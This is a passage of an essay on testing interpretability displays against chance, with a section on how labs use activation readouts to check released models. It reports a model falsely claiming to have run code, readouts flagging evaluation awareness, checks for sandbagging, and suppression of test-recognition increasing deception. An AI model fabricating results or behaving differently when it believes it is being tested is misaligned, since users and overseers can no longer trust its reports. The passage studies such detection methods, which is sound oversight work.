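| Geography | Even the embeddings do much better | The last layers do significantly better, by a small amount |

The probes did better than guessing in all three cases. They did better than the randomized-network baseline in only two, and by smaller margins than they had over guessing.

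The geography result would probably have been different if the researchers had randomized the embeddings too. Pythia learned its embeddings in training, so the 45% also comes from training. Because the baseline keeps those embeddings, the test measures only what the later layers add.

A small p-value shows that training changed the score, but not that the network contains the mechanism a researcher has in mind. It also cannot show which of several circuits that explain the same behaviour is the right one.

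### Choosing what to randomize

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds of comparison, which answer different questions.

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Is there any relationship between the activations and the labels? |
| Fully randomized network | Did training contribute to the pattern? |
| Trained embeddings, randomized layers | Did the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
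| Randomly rotated layer | Does the pattern depend on individual neurons? |
| Partly trained network | Had the pattern already appeared earlier in training? |

Shuffling is the easiest control, but it can be far too weak. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied small networks that had learned to solve physics equations, such as the one describing how heat spreads along a rod. Each network takes a position and a time and outputs the solution at that point. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and looked for latents that tracked physical quantities, such as how steep the solution is.

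When they shuffled each quantity's values among the points and recalculated the correlations, every quantity they tried passed the test easily. As with the motor cortex recordings, shuffling destroys the smoothness of the real data. With 4,000 test points, shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of only about 0.016, so a correlation of 0.08 would be five standard deviations above zero. Two unrelated smooth curves can easily correlate much more strongly than that, just as two unrelated prices that both rose over a decade would.

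Patil and colleagues compared each network with 5 untrained networks and 15 trained on other equations. The best latent beat the 95th percentile of the comparison networks for 13 of 25 physical quantities, and a probe on the whole layer did so for 16. For the heat equation, one latent had a correlation of 0.80 with the curvature of the solution, but the comparison networks did just as well. The solution was too smooth and simple to distinguish the heat network from the others, even though that network had solved its equation almost perfectly.

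Sharp features gave clearer results. In a network that modelled a shock wave, a probe explained 85% of the variation in steepness, compared with 43% at the 95th percentile of the comparison networks. Patil and colleagues then wrote down five predictions about three new equations before training networks on them, and all five were correct. One was that a probe for the size of the solution, which any network can represent, would not do clearly better on these networks than on the comparison networks. Including this prediction was a good idea because it showed that the test could give a negative result.

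However, a network's latents can beat those of the comparison networks even when the network fails at its task. For one equation, the networks had an average error of 98%, yet their latents beat the comparison for all four quantities tested.

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. An AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about the geometry of two models trained on gene activity, such as whether genes that regulate one another lie close together. About 40 had at least some support in the expected direction, and about 27 passed the main comparison chosen for them. Fewer than 15 passed the strictest comparison, which required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every kind of null data.

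At a 5% threshold, about 7 of 141 false hypotheses would pass a single comparison by chance, so some of the 27 could easily be false. Kendiukhov also required results to hold across different tissues and sets of genes, which should lower the number that pass by chance. At least 15 hypotheses had large effects that disappeared under stricter comparisons. In one case, all 24 individual tests pointed in the expected direction, but none of the six groups of tests survived.

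One hypothesis was that the genes form loops in the models' activation space. The loops were significant relative to shuffled activations in at least 11 of 12 layers in every tissue. Kendiukhov then linked each gene to its nearest neighbours and rewired the links at random, keeping the number of links per gene the same. The loops were not significant relative to these rewired networks in any of 24 tests, so the comparison with shuffled activations had shown only that the activations were not completely disordered.

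A comparison can be too strict for the claim being tested. One measure of distance between genes helped identify pairs in which one gene regulates the other. Kendiukhov then compared these pairs only with pairs that were active together to a similar degree. The benefit fell by about half and was no longer significant in two of the three tissues. This is the right comparison for testing whether the model represents regulation specifically, but genes are often active together because one regulates the other, so matching on shared activity may also remove some of what the model has learned about regulation. The comparison is too strict for testing the broader claim that the model has learned which genes work together.

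## Designing a lineup for an activation display

Suppose a researcher records a layer of 4,096 units while a language model makes 50 honest and 50 deceptive statements. These numbers match the earlier example of pure noise, but here the researcher doesn't know whether the activations differ between the two kinds of statement. They make a scatterplot whose horizontal axis is the direction between the two class averages and whose vertical axis is the perpendicular direction along which the activations vary most. Honest statements appear in blue on the left and deceptive ones in orange on the right, with a clear gap between them.

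A lineup could test whether this gap is wider than chance would produce. Nobody seems to have published a lineup of activation displays, so the procedure below is a proposal. Statisticians have tried most of its parts on other kinds of plot.

### The claim and new data

The researcher first writes down the claim, for example "In layer 20, activations differ between honest and deceptive statements." They also record every choice they could have made differently, such as the layer, the word at which they read the activations, and any statements they left out. *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization* (Pu and Kay) uses the term "forking paths problem" for unaccounted-for flexibility in an analysis that makes the conclusions unreliable. A researcher can run into this problem without doing any statistical tests, just by trying several layers and keeping the best-looking plot.

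The original scatterplot shouldn't go into the lineup, because the researcher has already noticed its gap. They can instead collect 50 new honest statements and 50 new deceptive ones and make the same plot from those. *Significance of Patterns in Data Visualisations* (Savvides, Henelius and colleagues, 2019) describes this approach for any data that splits into independent parts. The analyst uses one part to form a hypothesis and the other to test it.

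### Making the null panels

The simplest null hypothesis is that the labels "honest" and "deceptive" have nothing to do with the activations. To make each of the 19 null panels, the researcher does the following:

1. Shuffle the labels among the 100 new statements, keeping 50 of each.
2. Recalculate the two class averages and the direction between them.
3. Recalculate the vertical axis.
4. Plot all the statements on the new axes, coloured by their shuffled labels.

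Refitting the axes matters for the same reason as in the wasp study. With this many units, noise alone can produce a gap of 12.8 standard deviations, so the null panels may have wide gaps too.

Buja and colleagues made a lineup like this from the gene activity of 72 patients with three types of leukaemia. They had 3,571 measurements per patient and used a program to find the two-dimensional projection that best separated the types. Most panels with shuffled labels still showed separate groups. The researchers themselves judged the real panel to have the clearest separation, which suggests a real difference between the types.

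Finding the real panel doesn't show that the class averages differ, because shuffling tests the broader hypothesis that both sets of activations have the same distribution. *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* gives an example with two groups of 50 points in 1,000 dimensions. Their distributions have the same true average, but one is more spread out. The distance between the sample averages was about the same as in shuffled data, but it was unusually large relative to the scatter within each group, because shuffling mixes points from both distributions in each group and so increases the scatter. Observers probably judge a gap relative to the scatter too, so they might pick the real panel only because the deceptive statements are more varied than the honest ones.

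### Drawing the panels

All 20 panels need the same colours, point sizes and rule for setting the axes. If the researcher sets the axis range from the real data alone, the real panel will fit its frame neatly while others have points cut off. Calculating the range from all 20 panels avoids this.

The order in which the software draws the points can also reveal which panel is real. If the file lists all the honest statements first, orange points will cover blue ones wherever they overlap in the real panel, but not in the null panels. Drawing the points in random order prevents this.

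Some displays plot real and null data together, with the real data in a different colour. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* points out that the colour makes the real data stand out, so the display can't test whether the pattern is visible without it.

The legend should use the labels "group 1" and "group 2", because a word like "deceptive" could influence what people see. Buja and colleagues raise the same issue about naming racial groups in a plot of wages.

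### Observers, question and threshold

Li and colleagues recommend making a lineup the first plot an analyst sees. A researcher who does this with the new statements can be the first observer.

Li and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person saw 20 lineups, including two easy ones to check their attention. The researchers excluded the 11 people, out of 454, who failed both checks. A lab could do the same, as long as the checks are separate from the lineup it is testing.

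Majumder and colleagues list a question from an earlier experiment that suits this claim: "Which of these plots has the most separation between the coloured groups?" Observers should also explain their choice. Buja and colleagues suggest recording how long observers take to choose and how confident they are.

The researcher also has to decide whether to let people answer that they see no difference. Long and Kay allowed this in an experiment, and found two participants who were about equally good at detecting a difference with most colour scales, although one was much more inclined to say there was none. A cautious observer might therefore miss the real panel when they would have picked it if they had to choose. Requiring a choice seems better for a test of a single display.

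Suppose ten observers each see the real panel among a fresh set of 19 null panels. If they choose independently, three correct picks give a p-value of about 0.0115 and two give about 0.086. The researcher therefore sets the threshold at three in advance and doesn't recruit more people if only two are right. The test has 83% power if each observer has a 40% chance of finding the real panel, but only 32% if that chance is 20%. Wickham's *Tools for Graphical Inference*, the manual for the nullabor package, describes a function that helps researchers choose the number of observers.

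Even with fresh null panels, the observers all see the same real plot, so their choices aren't fully independent. The last column of the table shows the result if every observer always picked the panel with the widest gap.

| Correct picks out of ten | p-value if observers are independent | p-value if everyone picks the widest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.0115 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 0.056 |
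| 5 | 0.00006 | 0.043 |

In that case, getting a p-value below 0.05 would take five correct picks. Real observers differ more than this, but asking about one specific feature probably makes their choices more alike. The problem disappears if each observer gets a real panel made from a different set of statements. Ten observers would require 1,000 statements, which is often feasible with a language model.

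### What different null panels test

Shuffled labels test only whether the two sets of activations differ. Other null panels test more specific claims about the same scatterplot.

| Null panels | What the lineup tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, with the axes refitted | Whether activations differ between honest and deceptive statements | A difference in wording is enough to make the real panel stand out |
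| Random directions as the horizontal axis | Whether this direction separates the groups better than an arbitrary one | A direction fitted to the plotted statements has an unfair advantage, so the researcher must fit it to other statements |
| The same statements in networks with randomized weights | Whether the separation depends on training | The trained network may stand out for irrelevant reasons, such as a few extreme activations |
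| The same statements in partly trained checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | Whether the separation became clearer later in training | Successive checkpoints resemble one another, so the real panel doesn't have a one in 20 chance of standing out |
| Matched texts, in two groups that are both honest but differ in wording as the original groups do | Whether the separation is greater than the wording explains | It is hard to match the wording without also changing the meaning |

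Suppose the deceptive statements contain the word "not" more often than the honest ones. Observers might easily find the real panel among panels with shuffled labels, because the model's activations differ when "not" is present. They would be right to reject the null hypothesis, but this would not be evidence that the model represents deception. If the null panels instead compared honest statements with and without "not", they might all show a gap similar to the one in the real panel, and observers would have trouble telling which panel was real.

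For a claim about deception, the matched texts are the most important comparison. Shuffling is easier and worth doing first, but it can be far too weak, as it was in the studies of physics networks and gene models. Matched texts take more work because each null panel needs its own set of statements. A language model could write the statements, but someone would have to check that they are honest and that the wording matches.

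### Shuffling related statements together

Simple shuffling can make a lineup misleading if some statements are closely related. Suppose the 100 statements are five paraphrases of each of 20 originals, ten honest and ten deceptive. Paraphrases probably have similar activations, so the plot may contain 20 small clumps. In the real panel, every clump has a single colour. If the researcher shuffles the 100 labels individually, most clumps in the null panels will have both colours. Observers will find the real panel even if the model's activations have nothing to do with honesty.

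The solution is to shuffle the labels of the 20 original statements and give all five paraphrases of a statement the same new label. Buja and colleagues did this in a lineup about wages, where each worker had between 1 and 13 measurements. They shuffled the race labels among workers, so all of a worker's measurements still shared one label.

If each honest statement is paired with a deceptive one about the same topic, the researcher should decide at random for each pair whether to swap its two labels. Shuffling labels across all the statements would put more statements about some topics in one group than in the other. These topic differences would widen the gaps between the groups in the null panels, making a real difference between honest and deceptive statements harder to find.

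### Correcting for selection

At a false positive rate of 5%, 1,000 displays with no pattern will produce about 50 false positives. One solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of displays to give a stricter threshold of 0.00005. With ten independent observers per display, at least six would have to pick correctly to meet that threshold, and 1,000 displays would need 10,000 evaluations. A lab could instead screen the displays with a numerical test, then run lineups on new data for only the few that pass.

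Selection can also affect a single lineup. Suppose the researcher looked at all 32 layers of the model and chose the one with the widest gap. That does no harm if they chose the layer using the first 100 statements and test it on new ones. But sometimes there is no new data, for example if the deceptive statements come from a few dozen real incidents.

If the researcher chose the real panel because its layer had the widest gap of 32, they have to select every null panel in the same way. For each null panel, they shuffle the labels once, apply the same shuffled labels to all 32 layers, refit the axes in each layer, and keep the layer with the widest gap. If they instead made each null panel from a single layer, they would be comparing the best of 32 layers with 19 ordinary panels. If the layers were independent, the real panel would then have the widest gap 32 times out of 51, or 63% of the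 time, even if the labels meant nothing. Real layers are correlated, so the advantage would be smaller, but it could still be large.

A lineup is harder to design if the researcher chose the layer because it looked striking instead of using a fixed rule. A colleague who doesn't know which labels are real could choose the most striking layer from each of the 20 sets, but they would have to look at 640 plots. It's much easier to choose the layer by a numerical score from the start.

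Savvides and colleagues developed a two-stage correction for analysts who look at one view of their data after another. It requires a numerical score for each pattern, such as the number of points in a region.

1. Within a view, the analyst calculates the scores for all the candidate patterns in both the real data and many null datasets. The p-value for each pattern then takes into account how often at least one pattern looks equally extreme by chance.
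2. The analyst multiplies the result by 2 in the first view, 4 in the second, 8 in the third, and so on. This keeps the overall chance of a false discovery below the chosen limit, however many views they look at.

One of their examples is a sharp rise in carbon monoxide between 7 and 9 on a March morning in 2004. Compared with the same hours on other weekdays, the rise had a p-value of 0.03. But an analyst could have noticed a rise at any time of day, and allowing for every two-hour period raised the p-value to 0.67.

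Strong patterns can remain significant after the correction. In data on 412 German districts, Savvides and colleagues noticed a cluster of rural districts in the east, with a corrected p-value of 0.002. They then included this cluster in the null data, so that it would no longer count as a discovery, and found a second cluster, of urban districts, with a corrected p-value of 0.004.

The same idea would help with the scatterplot of statements. Suppose a lineup confirms the gap, and the researcher then notices that the deceptive statements form two clumps. To test the clumps, they need new null panels that contain the gap but not the clumps. They could simulate each group from a single bell curve with that group's average and spread.

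The penalty for later views grows quickly. By the tenth view, the analyst has to multiply the p-value by 1,024, so someone who looks through 32 layers in order will have almost no power left for the last ones. Analysts should therefore start with the layer they care about most. In a simulation by Savvides and colleagues, analysts who were very likely to test the right pattern first could detect it even among 1,000 candidates, while those who mostly guessed often failed to detect it among far fewer.

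Pu and Kay suggest another approach for analysts who want to estimate the size of an effect rather than test whether it exists. These analysts can shrink each estimate towards the overall average, and shrink it more if it is based on less data. If one layer out of 32 shows a wide but uncertain gap, a plot of the shrunken gaps would make that layer look less exceptional.

### Lists and heatmaps

The researcher could also list the ten statements that score highest on the direction and ask whether they have something in common. A lineup of 20 such lists would contain 200 statements, which is a lot to read. A lineup of five lists would be shorter, but each observer would have a 20% chance of being right by luck, so ten observers would need at least five correct picks (p = 0.033).

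The null lists could contain random statements or the top statements for random directions. Standing out from the second kind is much harder, as the BERT study showed. If the display highlights the words with the strongest activations, the null lists need highlights chosen by the same rule. If the researcher found the direction by searching 16,384 sparse autoencoder latents for the tidiest list, each null list should be the tidiest from 16,384 random directions.

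For heatmaps, the closest example is a lineup of six maps of cancer deaths in Texas, made by Wickham and colleagues. One map shows real data, and the other five come from a simulation in which deaths in one area are unrelated to deaths nearby. This null hypothesis would be too weak for most activation heatmaps. A saliency map with shuffled pixels would look like static, so observers would pick the real map because it was smooth. Maps of the same photograph from networks with randomized weights would be a better comparison, since they can keep the photograph's outlines.

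In a text heatmap, neighbouring words may have similar colours because the activations change gradually. To keep this similarity in the null panels, the researcher could slide the whole sequence of colours along the text by a random number of words, moving any that run off the end back to the beginning. The colours would then no longer match the words that produced them. Observers would need to read the text to find the real heatmap, so a suitable question might be "In which panel do the coloured words have the most in common?" This method could fail if activations are always unusual at the start of a text, because the null panels would show those unusual colours in the middle.

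### Lineup or numerical test

For the original claim, a numerical test is simpler. The researcher fits the direction to the first 100 statements, scores the 100 new ones on it, and calculates the difference between the two groups' average scores. They then shuffle the labels of the new statements 9,999 times and count how often the difference is at least as large as the original. They don't need to refit the direction, because the new labels weren't used to fit it. The p-value can be as low as 0.0001, and the test needs no observers.

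The test can also detect gaps that people would miss. Suppose the true gap between the groups, along the fitted direction, is 0.6 standard deviations. With 50 new statements in each group, the test would detect it about 85% of the time at the 5% level. But a line halfway between the groups would put only 62% of the statements on the correct side. A scatterplot would therefore show two heavily overlapping clouds, and few observers would be likely to notice the gap.

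If there are too few statements to hold any back, the researcher can use the direction-projection-permutation test, which refits the direction after each shuffle. The R package *diproperm* (Allmon, Marron and Hudgens, 2020) implements this test. As with a lineup that uses shuffled labels, neither numerical test can distinguish deception from wording, and both require care with paraphrases and pairs.

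A lineup is more useful when nobody knows in advance what the pattern will look like. The numerical test above measures only one gap, so it would miss a ring, a curve or a third group that left the averages unchanged. Observers might notice any of these if the question they are asked is general enough. They may also be less affected by how the data are distributed. Li and colleagues found that the power of conventional tests varied considerably with the distribution of a model's predictions, while observers' power to detect curves hardly changed.

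A lineup is also the better choice for testing whether people can trust what they see in a particular kind of display. If a team routinely judges models by looking at scatterplots, a numerical test of one gap won't measure how often the team would see an equally convincing gap in null panels.

In the honesty example, the numerical test on new statements should come first, preferably with matched texts as well as shuffled labels. A lineup would be worth the extra effort if the researcher wants to claim more about the picture, such as that the deceptive statements form two distinct groups.

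## Checking visual evidence before a safety decision

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on the tests it ran before release, with each major model. Its 2026 cards use evidence from the model's activations as well as its behaviour, so they show where a check against chance could be used in a real safety assessment.

### Interpretability evidence in system cards

In its February card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes sparse autoencoders and other interpretability methods as practical tools. In the summary of its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware, while carrying out some of its reckless actions, that they are transgressive.

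A newer kind of display describes activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an activation vector into a short text and another to turn the text back into a vector. The training score depends on how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original, according to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, so it does not directly measure whether the text is true.

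Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes an investigation that used this method. A Claude-based investigator read the readouts alongside transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning, looking for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model wrote. Claude grouped the findings into clusters, and people reviewed them.

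In one transcript, the model could not run code but wrote that one version of a game strategy won decisively "in my runs". The readouts at those words included "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Anthropic labels this cluster "fabrication awareness". In another transcript, the model gave emotional support to a simulated user, and the readouts described the conversation as a graded exercise although nobody had mentioned grading.

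Anthropic concluded that the findings were consistent with those from earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment. The card's section on this analysis reports no comparison with random or shuffled activations, or with unflagged transcripts. An investigator told to look for hidden awareness may report it in ordinary transcripts too, much as people told to expect faces reported them in noise.

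A matched comparison would be fairly easy for the coding example. Anthropic could collect sessions in which the model actually ran the code and reported the result in similar words. If the readouts also described those reports as invented, the readouts would be poor evidence that the model knew it was making something up in the coding example.

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports such a comparison for readouts about being tested. Readouts registered an evaluation on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark but on under 1% of real traffic from users who had opted in, so they don't register one everywhere. However, ordinary coding requests would be a closer match than general traffic, because the benchmark consists entirely of coding problems.

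Sparse autoencoders appear in the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, lists latents labelled "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, explains that Anthropic also looked for internal signs that the model recognised a test without mentioning it, then intervened by suppressing those signs to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

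The November card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on internal evidence too, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes.

These analyses affect decisions indirectly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons to think that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One is the alignment assessment, which includes these analyses alongside many behavioural tests. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not because of anything in the readouts.

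### How often a positive result is right

Suppose a lab tests every suspicious display on new data, and 5% of the displays reflect a real problem, such as a model hiding its intentions. The test has 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. Out of 1,000 suspicious displays:

- 50 reflect a real problem, and the test detects 40 of them.
- 950 do not, and about 48 of them pass the test anyway.

A positive result is therefore right about 46% of the time (40 out of 87.5). The test is still useful, because a positive result raises the probability of a real problem from 5% to 46%.

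The same calculation is easier with odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of a real problem by power divided by the false positive rate, here 0.80/0.05 = 16, so starting odds of 1 to 19 rise to 16 to 19. A negative result multiplies the starting odds by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

| Share of suspicious displays with a real problem | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
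|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

A second positive result on fresh data would multiply the odds by 16 again, raising the probability in the 5% case to about 93%. This holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests respond to the same difference in wording, the second adds very little.

The 46% is also optimistic because the 5% false positive rate applies only to displays with no pattern. Some displays have a real but harmless pattern, such as one caused by the word "not" in the earlier example. A test against shuffled labels should detect such a pattern as readily as one caused by a real problem.

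Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 displays reflect a real problem, 200 show a real but harmless pattern and 750 show nothing. With 80% power for both kinds of pattern, the test gives about 238 positive results, of which 40, or 17%, indicate a real problem. Matched texts are worth the extra effort because they can remove many of the 160 positive results that come from harmless patterns.

Nobody knows the starting percentage for a frontier model, though it is probably higher for transcripts that monitoring has flagged than for a random sample. A lab could still run the calculation with several values and see whether its decision changes.

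### When a display fails to stand out

If observers can't tell the real display from the null ones, how strongly this suggests the model is safe depends on the test's power. Suppose each observer has a 20% chance of finding the real panel among 20 when there is a problem, and the starting probability of a problem is again 5%.

| Independent observers | Correct picks needed | Power | Probability of a problem after a failed lineup |
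|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 3 | 32% | 3.5% |
| 35 | 5 | 86% | 0.8% |

With one observer, the failure barely changes anything. Even ten observers reduce the probability by less than a third.

Whether the drop matters depends on the costs. If missing a real problem would be 50 times as costly as an unnecessary investigation, investigating is worthwhile whenever the probability is above about 2%. The lab should then keep investigating after a failed lineup with one or ten observers, but could reasonably stop after one with 35. (Stopping means dropping this particular suspicion. The model could have a different problem.)

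These figures also hold only if a real problem would be visible in the display. A scatterplot of layer 20 may show nothing if the relevant information is in layer 30, and a t-SNE map can mix rare cases with ordinary ones. Planting a weak signal in the same kind of display would give a better estimate of power than guessing 20%.

Negative results from behavioural checks have similar limits. For the September card, Anthropic checked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A grader model found no clear sign of it in 500 randomly chosen transcripts from chemical and biological evaluations. Even if the grader catches every case, finding none in 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6% (95% upper limit). If it catches only half of them, the limit rises to 1.2%.

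### Should a claim beat a null first?

One view is that nobody should rely on an interpretability claim until it has beaten an explicit null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* made this a formal test against randomized networks. The best argument for this view is that the check usually takes little effort and comes before everything else. If a method gives equally convincing results when the supposed mechanism is absent, asking more people to look at those results won't help.

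Readouts of activations in words show why such checks matter. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders that began training with deliberately bad guesses, such as saying that a baking recipe was about dogs. After training, such an autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as accurately as one that began with plausible guesses, though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Even for the autoencoder that began with plausible guesses, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6%.

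The researchers judged plausibility from the text the model was reading, because they had no way to know what its activations represented. They also say they are uncertain whether the result holds at larger scale. But a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a description is believable, let alone true.

The main objection to requiring labs to beat a null is that the null can be too easy. Shuffled labels are easy to beat in many activation datasets, so a lab that reported only this comparison could make a weak claim look well tested. The requirement would therefore achieve little unless labs also had to justify their choice of null.

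### Is usefulness a better test?

Another view is that researchers should judge a display by whether it helps someone with a task, such as finding what is wrong with a model. A display can help even if many of its leads are false, provided that people check them. A null comparison can't measure this usefulness, because it tests the display separately from the investigation that uses it.

The strongest evidence for this view comes from models with known faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish in an automated benchmark. Agents with natural language readouts did better than the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This result is more relevant to a lab choosing tools for its auditors than a p-value for one display.

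An agent might solve a test case using three true readouts while ignoring ten false ones, so its success is weak evidence that any individual readout is true. In a real investigation, there is no known answer to check the readouts against. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that readouts can contain false claims and depend on the layer examined, so even repeated themes need independent checks.

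A benchmark in which every model has a fault also favors agents that always report one over more cautious agents. Adding models with no planted fault would let researchers measure the false positive rate. Giving some agents readouts from unrelated transcripts would show whether the content of the readouts helped or whether agents just benefited from having more text to think about. These additions would give the usefulness test its own null controls and largely resolve the disagreement between the two views.

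Planted faults may still be easier to find than natural ones, as Casper and colleagues warned about the triggers in their image classifier.

### Does intervening settle the matter?

A third view is that researchers should change the activations instead of debating how they look. If removing a direction changes what the model does while everything else stays the same, the direction affects the model's behaviour, which looking at a visualization cannot establish. Controlled experiments use the same reasoning. This approach is appealing for safety work because a lab can suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test and see directly whether it behaves worse when it no longer recognises the test.

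All Things How, a technology site, reports that suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. However, any disturbance as large as the suppression might have made the model behave worse. Suppressing unrelated directions by the same amount would test this.

An intervention can have exactly the predicted effect even if the model never uses the hypothesized mechanism. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied a method that searches for a direction in the model's activations and then tests it. The method takes the activation along that direction from one input, inserts it while the model processes another, and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

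The example begins with an absurd hypothesis, that a model uses the gender of a sentence's subject to choose between "is" and "are". In a hypothetical model with invented numbers, one neuron records gender, with −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", but its output is connected to nothing. A separate direction controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are".

1. "The man next to the counter" has the activations (−1, −0.5), with gender first and the verb second. "The woman next to the counter" has (1, −0.5). Both correctly lead to "is".
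2. The search picks the diagonal direction, which gives the two numbers equal weight. Their sum is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman.
3. The researcher swaps the woman's value into the man's sentence. Moving along the diagonal until the sum is 0.5 adds 1 to each number and gives (0, 0.5).
4. The verb number is now positive, so the model writes "are".

The intervention worked as the hypothesis predicted, but the model still doesn't use gender to choose verbs. The diagonal direction combines a signal the model ignores with one it uses for something else. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that such directions exist under fairly broad conditions, and they find one for this nonsensical rule in Pythia-1b, a small language model.

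They found another for a rule that researchers had taken seriously. Llama-3.1-8B might have an internal signal for carrying a one when it adds two-digit numbers. If it does, changing the signal in 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and an intervention could do this.

But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions the search had found, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than chance would suggest, but tiny for a signal that should matter whenever the ones digits add up to ten or more, as they do in 45 of the 100 possible pairs. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that addition doesn't depend on those dimensions, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

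Parasite features are mainly a danger when a search optimizes the direction to make the intervention succeed. It should be safer to choose the direction without using the output and then test it once, though Sutter and colleagues suspect that probes and sparse autoencoders could have similar problems. A good control is to run the same search for a rule that the model certainly doesn't follow. If that search also succeeds, success on the real hypothesis is much weaker evidence.

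Interventions also involve choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines circuits, which are sets of connections that are supposed to explain a behaviour. Researchers find them by estimating how the output would change if they altered each connection. Mahale tested GPT-2 small, an old language model, on completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

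Mahale varied seven choices, including how to alter the connections and how to measure the effect, using only settings from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that could support a claim about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves.

Pairs of combinations gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41.1% of the total) was that a widely distributed set of components in the early layers was responsible for the behaviour. The next most common (28.5%) was that a small set in the late layers was responsible. Holding the measure of effect constant lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%. Even when Mahale held circuit size constant and compared only whether the claims named early, middle or late layers, 27.1% of pairs differed.

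The percentages come from one small model and one task, and may be very different elsewhere. The circuits were not meaningless, since their claims disagreed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same size. Before Mahale controlled for size, the random circuits misleadingly looked more stable than the real ones, because large random circuits touch every component and so always produce the same claim.

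The circuit claims were therefore not dependable, even though they beat chance. For evidence that companies file with regulators, Mahale suggests also requiring that a large majority of reasonable analyses support the same claim. The loosest version of this rule requires 80%, about twice the share that supported the most common claim. A lab could apply the same rule to a scatterplot or a readout by repeating the analysis with other layers, word positions and training runs, and reporting how often it reaches the same conclusion.

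### From a pattern to a mechanism

Intervening answers a different question from visual inspection, but it doesn't settle everything that inspection leaves open. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates the questions to answer between noticing a pattern and claiming a mechanism. The table applies these questions to the readouts about the invented coding result.

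| What has to be established | Question about the readouts |
|---|---|
| How the result depends on measurement | Would another layer or a separately trained autoencoder give the same description? |
| The right thing to study | Is the information in one direction, many directions or a circuit? |
| Whether the model uses the information | Does removing it change what the model writes? |
| What role it plays | Does it lead the model to invent the result, or only record that the result is invented? |
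| How the parts fit together | Which earlier components produce the information, and which later ones respond to it? |
| What stays the same | Does the explanation hold for other tasks and for the released model? |

The last question has practical importance here, because all the activations in Anthropic's analysis came from an early snapshot of the model.

Hu and colleagues use birdsong to explain why suppressing a component can disrupt a behavior that the component doesn't control. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its singing, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing affects singing by disturbing other circuits downstream. Suppressing a direction in a language model could mislead researchers in the same way if later layers respond badly to activations they don't normally receive.

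A lab can answer these questions in any order and can act before answering all of them. A readout that has beaten a matched comparison is reason enough to delay a release and investigate, even if nobody knows what the signal does. Before telling the public that a model "is aware" of wrongdoing, a lab should at least show that the readouts differ between real and invented results, and that the difference survives a change of layer and autoencoder. That would support the claim that "the activations distinguish real results from invented ones," but claiming that "the model knew and chose to mislead" would also require evidence that the information affects what the model writes.
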